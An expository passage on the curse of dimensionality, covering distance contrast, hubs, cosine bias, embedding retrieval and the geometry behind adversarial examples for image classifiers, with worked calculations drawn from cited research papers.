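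The exceptions are distributions with too much probability at or near zero. Suppose two points are lists of answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and they differ on each question with probability 1/2. They differ on about 5,000 questions, with a standard deviation of 50, or 1%. The Lp distance is the number of differences raised to the power 1/p, which is 100 when p = 0.01. A 1% difference in that number then becomes a factor of 2.7 in the distance. Tyukin and colleagues also proved that every distribution with independent, bounded coordinates has such exceptions arbitrarily close to it. We can create one by giving each coordinate a tiny chance of being exactly zero.

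In the yes-or-no example, though, every p ranks the points in the same order, because taking a root never changes which of two numbers is larger. The contrast has increased enormously, but every point's nearest neighbours are the same. Squaring all Euclidean distances likewise doubles small relative differences without changing any ranking. High contrast therefore doesn't prove that a distance measure finds better neighbours.

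### Testing contrast against classification

Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020) tested this in *Fractional Norms and Quasinorms Do Not Help to Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality*, using 37 two-class tasks from databases with 4 to 5,000 coordinates. They classified each item by a majority vote among its nearest neighbours and compared eight values of p, from 0.01 to infinity. In random data from the unit cube, smaller values of p almost always gave more contrast, though the differences faded in high dimensions. If contrast determined accuracy, p = 0.01 should have given the highest accuracy.

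The next table shows how often each value gave the highest or lowest accuracy when Mirkes and colleagues used 11 neighbours and rescaled every coordinate to variance 1. Tied values are all counted.

| p | Tasks with the highest accuracy | Tasks with the lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 7 |
| infinity | 1 | 13 |

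The value of p with the most contrast was among the worst, probably because p determines how much a few large differences count relative to many small ones. Under L2, one coordinate that differs by 1 counts as much as 100 coordinates that differ by 0.1. Under L1 it counts as much as ten, and for p = 0.5 as much as about three. For p = 0.01 the size of a difference hardly matters, and under L-infinity only the largest difference counts, so both extremes discard most of the information in the data.

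Mirkes and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3, 5, 7 and 11 neighbours, three ways of scaling the data and three measures of quality, giving 36 rankings. L1 had the best average rank in 18 of them, p = 0.5 in 15 and L2 in 3, but none of the three ever differed significantly from the best. They concluded that the choice between them makes no significant difference. This is slightly too strong, because L2 was slightly worse than L1 in most of the direct comparisons with 11 neighbours, though those comparisons did not correct for the number of tests.

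Their test also provides little evidence about data with a high intrinsic dimension. One of their estimates of intrinsic dimension depends on how easily a flat boundary separates each point from the others. By this estimate, only one data set exceeded 17, and the data set with 5,000 coordinates came to about 10. The results are good evidence that L1 is a reasonable default and that contrast is a poor guide to accuracy, but most of these data sets had probably not lost much contrast.

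### Cosine similarity

Programs that compare texts often use the cosine of the angle between two vectors instead of a distance. The cosine ignores the vectors' lengths, which is useful when a long document and a short one deal with the same subject. But cosines also concentrate in high dimensions. If both vectors have length 1, their squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so the two measures rank points identically. Random directions are nearly perpendicular when d is large, so unrelated vectors all have nearly the same cosine, close to 0.

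If the coordinates do not average zero, cosine scores cluster around a value other than zero. When each coordinate is drawn independently from a distribution with mean m and variance v, the cosine between two unrelated vectors approaches m²/(m² + v) as the dimension d grows. For vectors drawn uniformly from the unit cube, this is 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees. A cosine of 0.75 may therefore indicate a close match in one collection and no relation in another.

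Subtracting the average from each coordinate removes this bias. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) tested this correction on seven kinds of random data. Without it, data with only positive values had a clearly positive average cosine at every dimension d. With the correction, the average was close to zero for all seven kinds from about d = 100, and the spread of the cosines fell as 1/√d.

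### Hubs

High dimension also affects which points turn up as neighbours. For a data set of n points, let N_k(x) be the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has k nearest neighbours, so the average of N_k is k. In two or three dimensions, most points have counts near k. In high dimensions, a few points, called hubs, appear in very many neighbour lists, while many others appear in none.

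Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009), in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, showed this by counting how often each of 10,000 random points in the unit cube appeared in the other points' lists of five nearest neighbours. In 3 dimensions, no point appeared in more than about a dozen lists, but in 100 dimensions some appeared in more than a hundred. They found the same pattern with Euclidean distance, Minkowski distance with p = 0.5, and cosine distance.

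The hubs were the points nearest the centre of the data. The correlation between a point's count and its distance from the centre was −0.02 at d = 3, −0.80 at d = 20 and −0.87 at d = 100.

If the origin is at the centre of the cube, the squared distance between points x and y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. The last term averages to zero over all y, so if x is close enough to the centre that |x|² is below average, its mean squared distance to the other points is below average by the same amount. For random points, |x|² has mean d/12 and standard deviation √(d/180), so some points are always closer to the centre than others.

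This small advantage has a large effect on how often a point appears in lists of nearest neighbours. From a typical query, the squared distances to the stored points have a spread of √(d/30). If a point's |x|² is two spreads below average, its squared distance from the query is lower by only 0.8 of that larger spread. To be among the 5 nearest of 10,000 points, a point's squared distance must be about 3.3 of these larger spreads below average. Few points get that close, so a reduction of 0.8 greatly improves a point's chances. When d is large, the point with the low |x|² is expected to appear in about 34 lists, against an average of 5. A point whose |x|² is two spreads above average is expected to appear in 0.03.

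In three dimensions, by contrast, the five nearest of 10,000 points typically lie within about 0.05 of the query. A point at the centre of the cube is then too far from a query near a corner to be among its five nearest, so being central doesn't make a point a near neighbour of more queries.

Hubs form only when some points are more central than others. If the data are spread evenly over a sphere, all points are equally far from the centre, so none is more likely than another to become a hub. Radovanović and colleagues noted such an exception for cosine distance with bell-curve data centred on the origin, because cosine distance depends only on direction and every direction is equally likely in these data.

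They measured the effect in 50 real data sets using the skewness of N_10. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few values lie far above the rest. In the 18 sets whose results they printed, it ranged from −0.014 for a set with ten coordinates to 1.98 for a collection of newsgroup messages. Across all 50, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension.

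In another test, they shuffled the values within each coordinate. This keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the links between coordinates, so the intrinsic dimension rises. For one set of handwritten digits, the skewness rose from 0.8 to 5.5. Reducing the dimensions by principal components analysis had little effect until the number remaining was close to the intrinsic dimension, so discarding redundant coordinates is not enough to remove hubs.

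A hub harms nearest-neighbour classification most when it belongs to a different class from the points that list it as a neighbour, because it then gives many of them the wrong vote. Giving such hubs less weight improved classification on several data sets. However, the total share of neighbours from the wrong class had almost no correlation with skewness (about 0.03) and depended mainly on how much the classes overlapped within clusters. Hubs therefore seem to concentrate errors on a few points more than they increase the total number of errors.

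Flexer and Schnitzer (2015), in *Choosing ℓp norms in high-dimensional spaces based on hub analysis*, asked whether a different p would reduce hubs. They chose seven data sets with strong hubs under Euclidean distance (p = 2), where the skewness of N_5 ranged from 2.9 to 43.1, and tried 16 values of p from 0.25 to 4. Euclidean distance never gave the best classification. On its own this is weak evidence against it, because if all 16 values were equally good, p = 2 would still not come first in any of the seven sets about 64% of the time.

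In three sets, the value of p that produced the fewest hubs also gave the highest accuracy, raising it by 0.9 to 9.3 percentage points. This value was 1 in two sets and 4 in the third, so a smaller p was not always better. In a set of only 300 texts, one version of the method chose p = 2.25, and accuracy fell by 12.3 points.

Rescaling the distances worked better than changing p in four of the seven sets. One such method, local scaling, divides the squared distance between two points by the product of their distances to their own tenth-nearest neighbours. A hub has many points close to it, so its tenth-nearest neighbour is near and its rescaled distances become larger. This partly offsets the hub's tendency to appear among other points' nearest neighbours.

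### Search over embeddings

An embedding is a vector that a model computes to represent a text, an image or another item. Common text models produce embeddings with 384 to 3,072 coordinates. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program turns a question into an embedding, finds the stored passages with the most similar embeddings, and gives those passages to a language model to use in its answer. If this search is unreliable, the language model may work from the wrong passages.

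Lopez Fune studied this risk in June 2026 with 500 random points in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As d grew, the cosine scores of the best candidates moved closer together and neighbour counts became more skewed. Small disturbances more often changed both the list of nearest neighbours and the first result. In a simplified retrieval test, searches found the relevant items less often.

The study used random data to separate the effect of geometry from the quirks of any one model. But when all points are independent, the nearest one to a query is nearest only by chance and has no meaningful relation to it. An embedding model learns to give related items similar vectors, so a good match should score well above unrelated items.

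In that case concentration can make the search easier. Suppose a relevant passage has a cosine of 0.4 with the question, and a million unrelated passages point in random directions. At d = 10, more than 100,000 of them would score higher than the relevant one. At d = 768, the cosines of unrelated passages have a standard deviation of 0.036, and the highest of the million would be about 0.18. At d = 3,072, the highest would be about 0.09. In both of these higher dimensions the relevant passage would come first by a wide margin, because the cosines of the unrelated ones are concentrated near zero.

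The newsgroup messages in the hub study are a real example of useful neighbours in very high dimensions, although they are an older kind of text data and not learned embeddings. Their estimated intrinsic dimension was 3,226, and their neighbour counts were the most skewed of the 18 printed results, yet about 48% of the ten nearest neighbours came from the same newsgroup as the message. With 20 groups of similar size, chance would give about 5%.

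Learned embeddings also have non-random directions. Many models group their vectors around a few common directions, which raises the cosines of unrelated items and reduces the margin. When several passages are almost equally relevant, their order is fragile in any dimension. The calculation explains why high dimension need not ruin a search, but a model's retrieval quality depends on how far it separates related items from unrelated ones.

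The shrinking gap between scores also does not fully explain instability. Among 500 random vectors, the two highest cosines with the query differ on average by about 0.3/√d. A random disturbance 10% as long as the query changes the difference between two scores by about 0.14/√d. Both shrink at the same rate, so once d is large, adding dimensions should not make the top result easier to displace. The growing instability that Lopez Fune measured therefore probably depends on how the size of the disturbance changes with d.

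As with classifiers, an aimed disturbance has a much larger effect than a random one of the same length. At d = 768, a disturbance that points from the first result's vector towards the second's changes the difference between their scores about 28 times as much. This factor is an upper limit for search over texts, because someone who edits a text cannot move its embedding in any direction they like. An attacker can, however, directly change each pixel value that an image classifier takes as input.

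## A linear classifier with many inputs: how small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how small a change to a picture's pixels can make a neural network misclassify it. For pictures the network classified correctly, they looked for the change of smallest L2 length that would make it choose another class. The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so they searched for an approximate one. For every network and picture they tried, they found a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original by eye. AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches. The root mean square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 pictures, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, where one step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004.

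Random changes do much less harm than deliberately chosen ones. Szegedy and colleagues tested small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 28 by 28 grey pixels, so d = 784. Two of these networks made no errors on their training images, but chosen changes with an average L2 length of 1.6 for one network and 1.8 for the other made them misclassify every image. Random noise of length 2.8 caused no errors in either. When the noise was ten times longer, people could hardly read the digits, yet about half the digits were still classified correctly.

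It was puzzling that a network could classify almost all new pictures correctly and yet misclassify pictures very close to every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which a random draw from the number line almost never hits, even though some lie arbitrarily close to every point. But this comparison does not explain why training produces such a classifier.

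Their results also suggested that the errors were not accidents of a single training run. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images, then altered test digits to fool one of them. When they enlarged the changes to an L2 length of 2.8, the other network misclassified 43% of these digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same length.

### Small changes with matching signs

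Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which begins with a linear classifier. Its score is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Suppose an attacker moves every coordinate by ε, upwards where raising the score requires it and downwards elsewhere. The i-th term then grows by ε|w_i|, so the score rises by

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|),

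which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights. If the weights keep the same average size as coordinates are added, this increase is proportional to d, while the L-infinity size of the change remains ε. If the attacker chose the signs at random instead, most of the terms would cancel and the effect would grow only as √d.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers choose these units because they make training easier. A network of ReLU units is exactly linear within any region of input space where the same units are active.

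To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the network's loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. They moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This "fast gradient sign method" needs one gradient calculation and no search. For a linear classifier with two classes, it finds the most harmful change possible when no pixel may change by more than ε. One such classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits changed by 0.25 per pixel.

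The next table shows their results for classifiers with ten classes. CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, rescaled here so that pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. A maxout network is built from units that output the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF network responds only to inputs near certain stored points.

| Classifier | Images | L-infinity size | Errors | Average confidence when wrong |
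|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The success of a single straight step is good evidence that these networks behave almost linearly over that distance, but weaker evidence that linearity explains the smallest harmful changes. Changing every MNIST pixel by 0.25 gives an L2 length of 7, about four times what Szegedy and colleagues had needed for their small networks. People can still read the digits, but the change is easy to see.

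The linear account also suggests why one adversarial example can fool several classifiers. If different networks learn roughly the same weights from the same task, a change designed to mislead one is likely to mislead the others. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the maxout and RBF networks both misclassified one, they agreed only 54.3% of the time.

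Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a maxout network on both ordinary and altered digits, which reduced its error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel instead, the rate was still 86.2%. A random change is nearly perpendicular to the direction that raises the loss, so training with noise rarely exposes the network to a harmful input.

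### An example with 10,000 coordinates

Suppose points in two classes, A and B, have 10,000 independent coordinates. Each coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and its mean is +0.05 in class A and −0.05 in class B. The sign of any one coordinate identifies the class only 52% of the time, but the sign of the sum identifies it almost every time. The sum averages +500 in class A and −500 in class B, with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. A classifier that chooses A when the sum is positive is wrong only when the sum falls more than five standard deviations from its mean in the direction of the other class, which happens about 3 times in 10 million.

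Subtracting 0.05 from every coordinate of a class A point with the average sum, 500, reduces the sum to zero and brings the point to the decision boundary. This change has an L2 length of 0.05 × √10,000 = 5, while the noise in the point has a length of about 100. Most other directions require much longer changes to reach the boundary.

| Direction of the change | L2 length needed | Typical change to each altered coordinate |
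|---|---|---|
| All coordinates equally, towards the boundary | 5 | 0.05 |
| A random direction | about 500 | about 5 |
| A single coordinate | 500 | 500 |

A random change moves the point towards or away from the boundary by only about 1/√d of the change's length, which here is a hundredth. Changing a single coordinate is no more effective, because all the weights are equal and that coordinate has only one of the 10,000. The point is therefore close to the boundary in one direction and far from it in nearly all others.

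The average point, at distance 5 from the boundary, is also 5 standard deviations from an error, because the noise along any direction has a standard deviation of 1, whatever the value of d. If d were 1,000,000 and the class means were ±0.005, the boundary would still be at distance 5 and the error rate would be the same, but the noise would have a length of 1,000. At a fixed error rate, the boundary therefore gets closer relative to the size of the data as d grows.

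No classifier could do better here, since summing the coordinates is the most accurate rule for these two classes. The class means are only 10 apart, and a point halfway between them is equally likely to belong to either class. Photographs are different, because viewers can see that an altered photograph still shows the same object. The example shows how a change can be tiny in every coordinate and large in their sum, but it doesn't explain why a network trained on photographs has its boundary so close to those photographs.

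### Random and worst-case directions

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) clearly distinguishes robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial changes. It suggests that adversarial examples arise because classifiers are too inflexible for the difficulty of their task. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) works out the gap between the two kinds of robustness for classifiers with curved boundaries, and also considers attacks that are partly random.

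In a partly random attack, the attacker may combine only m directions, chosen at random, but looks for the most harmful combination of them. With m = 1 this amounts to noise in one random direction, and with m = d the attacker can use any direction at all. If the boundary is flat, the shortest change available to the attacker is, with high probability, about

√(d/m)

times the distance to the boundary. When m is small, the factor varies considerably from one draw to another. The formula holds because any m coordinates of a random direction account for about m/d of its squared length. The attacker can therefore use only a share √(m/d) of the direction that leads straight to the boundary, and the change must be longer to compensate. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, an attacker with 100 random directions would need a length of about 50 instead of 5.

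A curved boundary may bend away before a long change reaches it, so the theorem requires that balls of a certain size fit against the boundary on both sides. Their radius must be at least 5(d/m)r, where r is the distance from the input to the boundary. A change of length √(d/m) × r travels far sideways, and over a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius R curves away from a flat surface by about s²/(2R). With s = √(d/m) × r and R = 5(d/m)r, this is a tenth of r, which is too little to affect the result much.

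Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, using 1,000 randomly chosen images for each. When an attack can use only a hundredth of the dimensions, the formula predicts that the shortest change that alters the label will be ten times as long as when it can use all of them. The measured averages were 10.4 to 11 times as long. They also restricted an attack to faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and rescaled at random. A combination of these words, too faint to see, changed a photograph's label to "pineapple".

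There is less evidence for a single random direction (m = 1). Fawzi and colleagues published averages only down to m = d/100, and they illustrate the case m = 1 with one photograph, for which √d is about 400. The theorem's condition is also very strict for m = 1, because the balls would need a radius more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues could only estimate the curvature from two-dimensional slices, and these estimates met the condition for m of about d/1,000. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including noise that affects only a few coordinates.

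The √d gap is a ratio between two distances, so it does not determine either of them. It explains how a network can withstand strong noise even when its inputs lie very close to a decision boundary, and Fawzi and colleagues called this resistance to noise a "blessing of dimensionality". It does not explain why the shortest distance to the boundary is so small.

### Gradients that grow with the number of pixels

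In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) examined networks' weights to find out how the L1 norm of the loss gradient depends on the input dimension. This norm matters because a small attack of L-infinity size ε raises the loss by about ε times the norm, just as it raises a linear score by ε times the L1 norm of the weights.

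Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that the average weight stays the same as inputs are added. In practice, engineers draw a unit's initial weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that its output stays roughly the same size. A typical weight on d inputs is then proportional to 1/√d, and the absolute values of all d weights add up to an L1 norm proportional to √d instead of d. Going from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels multiplies d by 64 and the effect of an aimed change by 8.

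Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds at the start of training for a broad class of ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A larger network has more paths from each pixel to the output, but the weights along them are smaller and exactly offset the increase, so the arrangement of the layers hardly matters. The theorems do not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Replacing certain layers with ones that average neighbouring values reduces the gradients.

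Training changes the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at every size. Accuracy on ordinary images did not depend on image size, but the L1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable to changes of a fixed L-infinity size. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually stopped it, but accuracy had begun to fall by then.

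Copying pixels adds no information and leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged, so the growth in vulnerability cannot come from the data. Averaging each block of copied pixels and passing the averages to the network for the original size gives a classifier for the enlarged pictures that is exactly as robust as the original network, because changing every pixel by at most ε changes each average by at most ε. Ordinary training did not produce such a classifier, but adversarial training gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size.

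Enlarged pictures are an artificial test, and the attacks on them were only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 80,000 real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, reduced to various smaller sizes. Vulnerability again grew with d. But with adversarial training, the full-size photographs gave a better trade-off than the reduced ones, so the extra detail helped the network when training discouraged large gradients. Experiments from 2026, described below, also tested the effect of resolution.

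They also found that gradients were larger on test images than on training images, and that this difference grew as √d. One explanation they offer is that training reduces the gradients near the training images, while elsewhere the network keeps some of the properties of its random starting weights.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear explanation ignores how the score itself grows with the number of inputs. Both the score and a change's effect on it are sums over d coordinates. If new coordinates resemble the old ones and receive similar weights, both sums grow in proportion to d, and the change has to be as large per coordinate as before to alter the classification.

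Researchers enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which raised the number of inputs from 784 to 40,000, and added a little noise at both sizes. They then trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to leave a wide margin between the classes, and its error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. The L2 length of the change needed to misclassify 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

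In another test, the right half of each image was black in one class and white in the other, and the left half contained random noise. The images had 100 by 100 pixels, so d was 10,000, as in the example with two classes above. A support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which is a change with an L2 length of about 35. A viewer would also place the resulting image between the classes. High dimension and a linear classifier are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. Whether they occur also depends on how strongly the classes differ in each coordinate compared with the variation within a class.

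These results can be reconciled with the √d growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found, though the two seem to conflict. If the weights match the difference between the classes, the terms of the score mostly have the same sign and add up as well as those of an aimed change. If the weights are random, the terms of the score partly cancel while those of an aimed change still add up, so the effect of the aimed change relative to the score grows as √d. The growth in a trained classifier therefore depends on how far training has replaced random weights with ones that match the data.

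Copies of the same pixel are always identical in the training data, so training does little to correct weights that respond to differences between them. An attacker can make the copies differ and exploit those weights. A support vector machine penalizes large weights, which removes those that do not help separate the training images. This is probably why the enlarged digits were no more fragile than the originals, while the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures were more fragile.

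Tanay and Griffin call the general mechanism boundary tilting. Suppose one class lies at (1, 0) in a plane and the other at (−1, 0), so that the second coordinate is always zero. The score x₁ separates the classes, with the boundary at distance 1 from each. The score x₁ + 10x₂ classifies both points identically, so ordinary test data cannot distinguish the two classifiers. But its boundary is tilted and passes within 0.1 of each point. Changing the second coordinate from 0 to −0.1 brings (1, 0) to this boundary.

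Tilting a classifier's boundary barely affects its accuracy if the data vary only slightly in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin calculated this for data that follow a bell curve with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of points, but it reduces a typical point's distance to the boundary to about a sixth. High-dimensional data such as images usually have many directions with little variation, so there are many ways to tilt a boundary with little effect on accuracy.

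Overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidental details of its training data, can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the black-and-white training images with noise. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the weight vector stayed within about 3 degrees of the line joining the class averages. Without the penalty, the classifier separated all the training images, including the noise, but its weight vector tilted by 87 degrees. Barely visible changes that looked like random noise could then make it misclassify images, much as they do with deep networks. On the MNIST digits, weakening the penalty in steps increased the angle from about 4 to 83 degrees, with the lowest test error at an intermediate setting.

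They suggested that adversarial examples for deep networks have the same cause, but they tested only linear classifiers. Overfitting is also an incomplete explanation, because Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples fooled networks trained on entirely different images. Directions of low variation shared by the training sets might explain some of this, but accidental details of one set would not. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. This would fit the results on enlarged pictures, where adversarial training made the extra pixels nearly harmless.

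### Networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weights don't depend on the data, so mathematicians can study the effect of dimension on its own. For a linear classifier with d-dimensional inputs, random weights and a threshold of 0, the cosine between the weight vector and any given input is typically about 1/√d in absolute value. The input's distance to the boundary is therefore typically about its L2 length divided by √d. For example, an input with 784 dimensions and an L2 length of 28 is typically only about 1 from the boundary.

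Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for networks with a fixed number of fully connected ReLU layers, each much narrower than the one before. When d is large, for any fixed nonzero input and almost every choice of random weights, a change of about the input's length divided by √d can flip the sign of the output. The bound also includes a factor that grows only logarithmically. An attacker can find the change by following the gradient in very small steps.

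The proof compares the size of the output with its slope. If the input has length √d, the output is very unlikely to exceed √(ln d), because random contributions mostly cancel. The gradient has length at least c, for some constant c, throughout a ball of radius √(ln d)/c around the input, because moving that far switches off too few units to shrink the gradient below c. Following the gradient therefore changes the output by at least c per unit of distance, and the output reaches zero before the path leaves the ball.

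This result holds for any distribution of inputs, including one whose classes are far enough apart that a robust classifier exists. The vulnerability of these random networks therefore comes from the networks, not the data.

Later work removed the requirement that layers shrink, and a 2025 proof covered convolutional networks but guaranteed only longer changes, according to Daniely and Mehalel's 2026 paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. Convolutional layers are harder to analyse because they use the same weights at every position, which leaves much less randomness. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into wave patterns that a convolutional layer processes separately, which let them bound how much the layer stretches each one. They proved that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step of bounded L2 length flips the sign of the output for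 an input whose values are at most 1. If most of those values are not close to zero, the step's length is again about the input's length divided by √d, which is essentially the smallest distance possible. The proof requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen much, and a smooth activation function (the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output). It therefore covers smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself.

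A random network has not learned to recognize anything, so flipping its output does not turn a right answer into a wrong one. More importantly, both proofs depend on how the output compares with the gradient, and training can change that. It can make the output large for pictures of each class, or make the gradient small near them, and either would move the boundary farther from those pictures. Daniely and Schacham also prove a version of their theorem for any weights, random or not, that meet certain conditions. One condition is that the output for the given input is small, which may not hold for a network trained to give confident answers.

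They also used gradient descent to search for adversarial examples against networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled each image to an L2 length of 28, and for most of the 1,000 images they found an adversarial example within a few units. This agrees with the predicted distance of about 1, up to a constant factor. But they tested only one value of d, so the result cannot show that the ratio of this distance to the image's length shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

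## Two concentric spheres: rare errors that lie close to almost every point

Nobody can write down the probability distribution of photographs, so it is hard to tell whether the geometry of photographs forces classifiers to have errors near them. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task with a simple, known geometry. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere the point is on.

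A perfect rule computes the point's L2 length and compares it with 1.15. An attacker has to move a point by 0.15 to change the resulting classification, whatever the dimension d. Gilmer and colleagues wanted to know what networks learn instead.

In their first experiment, they set d to 500 and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 50 million points, never using a point twice. The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, so its true error rate on each sphere is very probably below 3 in 10 million.

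Next they searched for errors. Starting from a random point, they took small steps along the gradient towards the wrong answer and rescaled the point to its original length after each step. The altered point stays on its sphere, so the right answer does not change, and it is as likely to appear in the data as any other point. They found errors at a mean L2 distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and even the closest pair among 10,000 are about 1.25 apart.

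When the search was free to leave the inner sphere, it found misclassified points at a mean distance of 0.08, about halfway to the ideal boundary. Many adversarial examples in this task lie on the data manifold, contrary to a popular explanation at the time that they lie off it, where there is no training data.

The effect appears only in high dimensions. With d = 2, the same network, trained on 100 points, learned to separate the two circles without any errors. The search began to find errors somewhere between 60 and 100 dimensions (versions of the paper differ on the number).

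### Why a cap is the best possible error set

To explain how errors can be so rare and yet so close, Gilmer and colleagues used an isoperimetric inequality. The best-known example is that, of all fields with a given area, a round one needs the least fence. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman showed in 1977 that, of all sets covering a given share of a sphere, a cap lies farthest from a random point on average. A cap is the part of the sphere that a flat cut slices off. If the same area is scattered in patches, more points have a patch nearby. The average distance to a cap is therefore an upper limit on the average distance to an error for every classifier with that error rate.

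Let the cap contain all points of the unit sphere whose first coordinate exceeds h. For large d, a single coordinate of a random point follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a bell-curve variable with standard deviation 1 is below t, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse function. The cap has probability μ if h = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d. A typical point has a first coordinate close to 0, so it lies near the equator and is about h away from the cap. The mean distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

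Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √d.

The table gives this limit for a sphere of radius 1.

| Error rate | d = 500 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 0.094 | 0.013 |

In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area ends about 11 degrees from the pole, and most of the sphere is far from it. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers the same share of the area reaches to within 6 degrees of the equator, and almost all the points lie near the equator. Even a cap with one ten-millionth of the area ends about 13 degrees from the equator.

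Moving the errors farther away requires a much lower error rate. To double the limit at d = 500 from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate has to fall from 1% to about 1 in 600,000.

The formula gives an upper limit on how far away errors can be, but they may be closer. The first network's error rate was so low that a cap of the same size would lie at least 0.22 from a typical point, but the search found errors at 0.18. Geometry explains most, but not quite all, of that closeness. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) bases the proof mentioned in the previous section on an inequality of the same kind, for rotations of d-dimensional space.

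### Trained networks compared with the limit

Gilmer and colleagues then compared trained networks with this limit at d = 500. They used three designs: the ReLU network from the first experiment, a much larger one with eight layers and over 29 million parameters, and a simple "quadratic" network. They trained each on five training set sizes, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. For each network, they estimated the error rate from 100,000 random points and the mean distance to the nearest error from 100 searches.

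All three designs came close to the limit. A few networks seemed to do slightly better than the limit allows, which can happen because both estimates are noisy and the search does not always find the nearest error. It was surprising that the networks came so close, since nothing in the training obviously favours errors that gather around a pole. Given how often they erred, the networks could hardly have been more robust, so training would have to make the errors rarer to push them farther away.

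This comparison excludes the most accurate networks because they made too few errors to count. With 100,000 test points, only error rates above roughly 1 in 100,000 can be measured, and at 1 in 100,000 the limit is 0.19.

### Wrong coefficients that cancel out

The quadratic network shows how a classifier can be almost always right without having learned the right rule. Its hidden units square their inputs, and after a suitable rotation of the axes its score for a point z is

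α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d².

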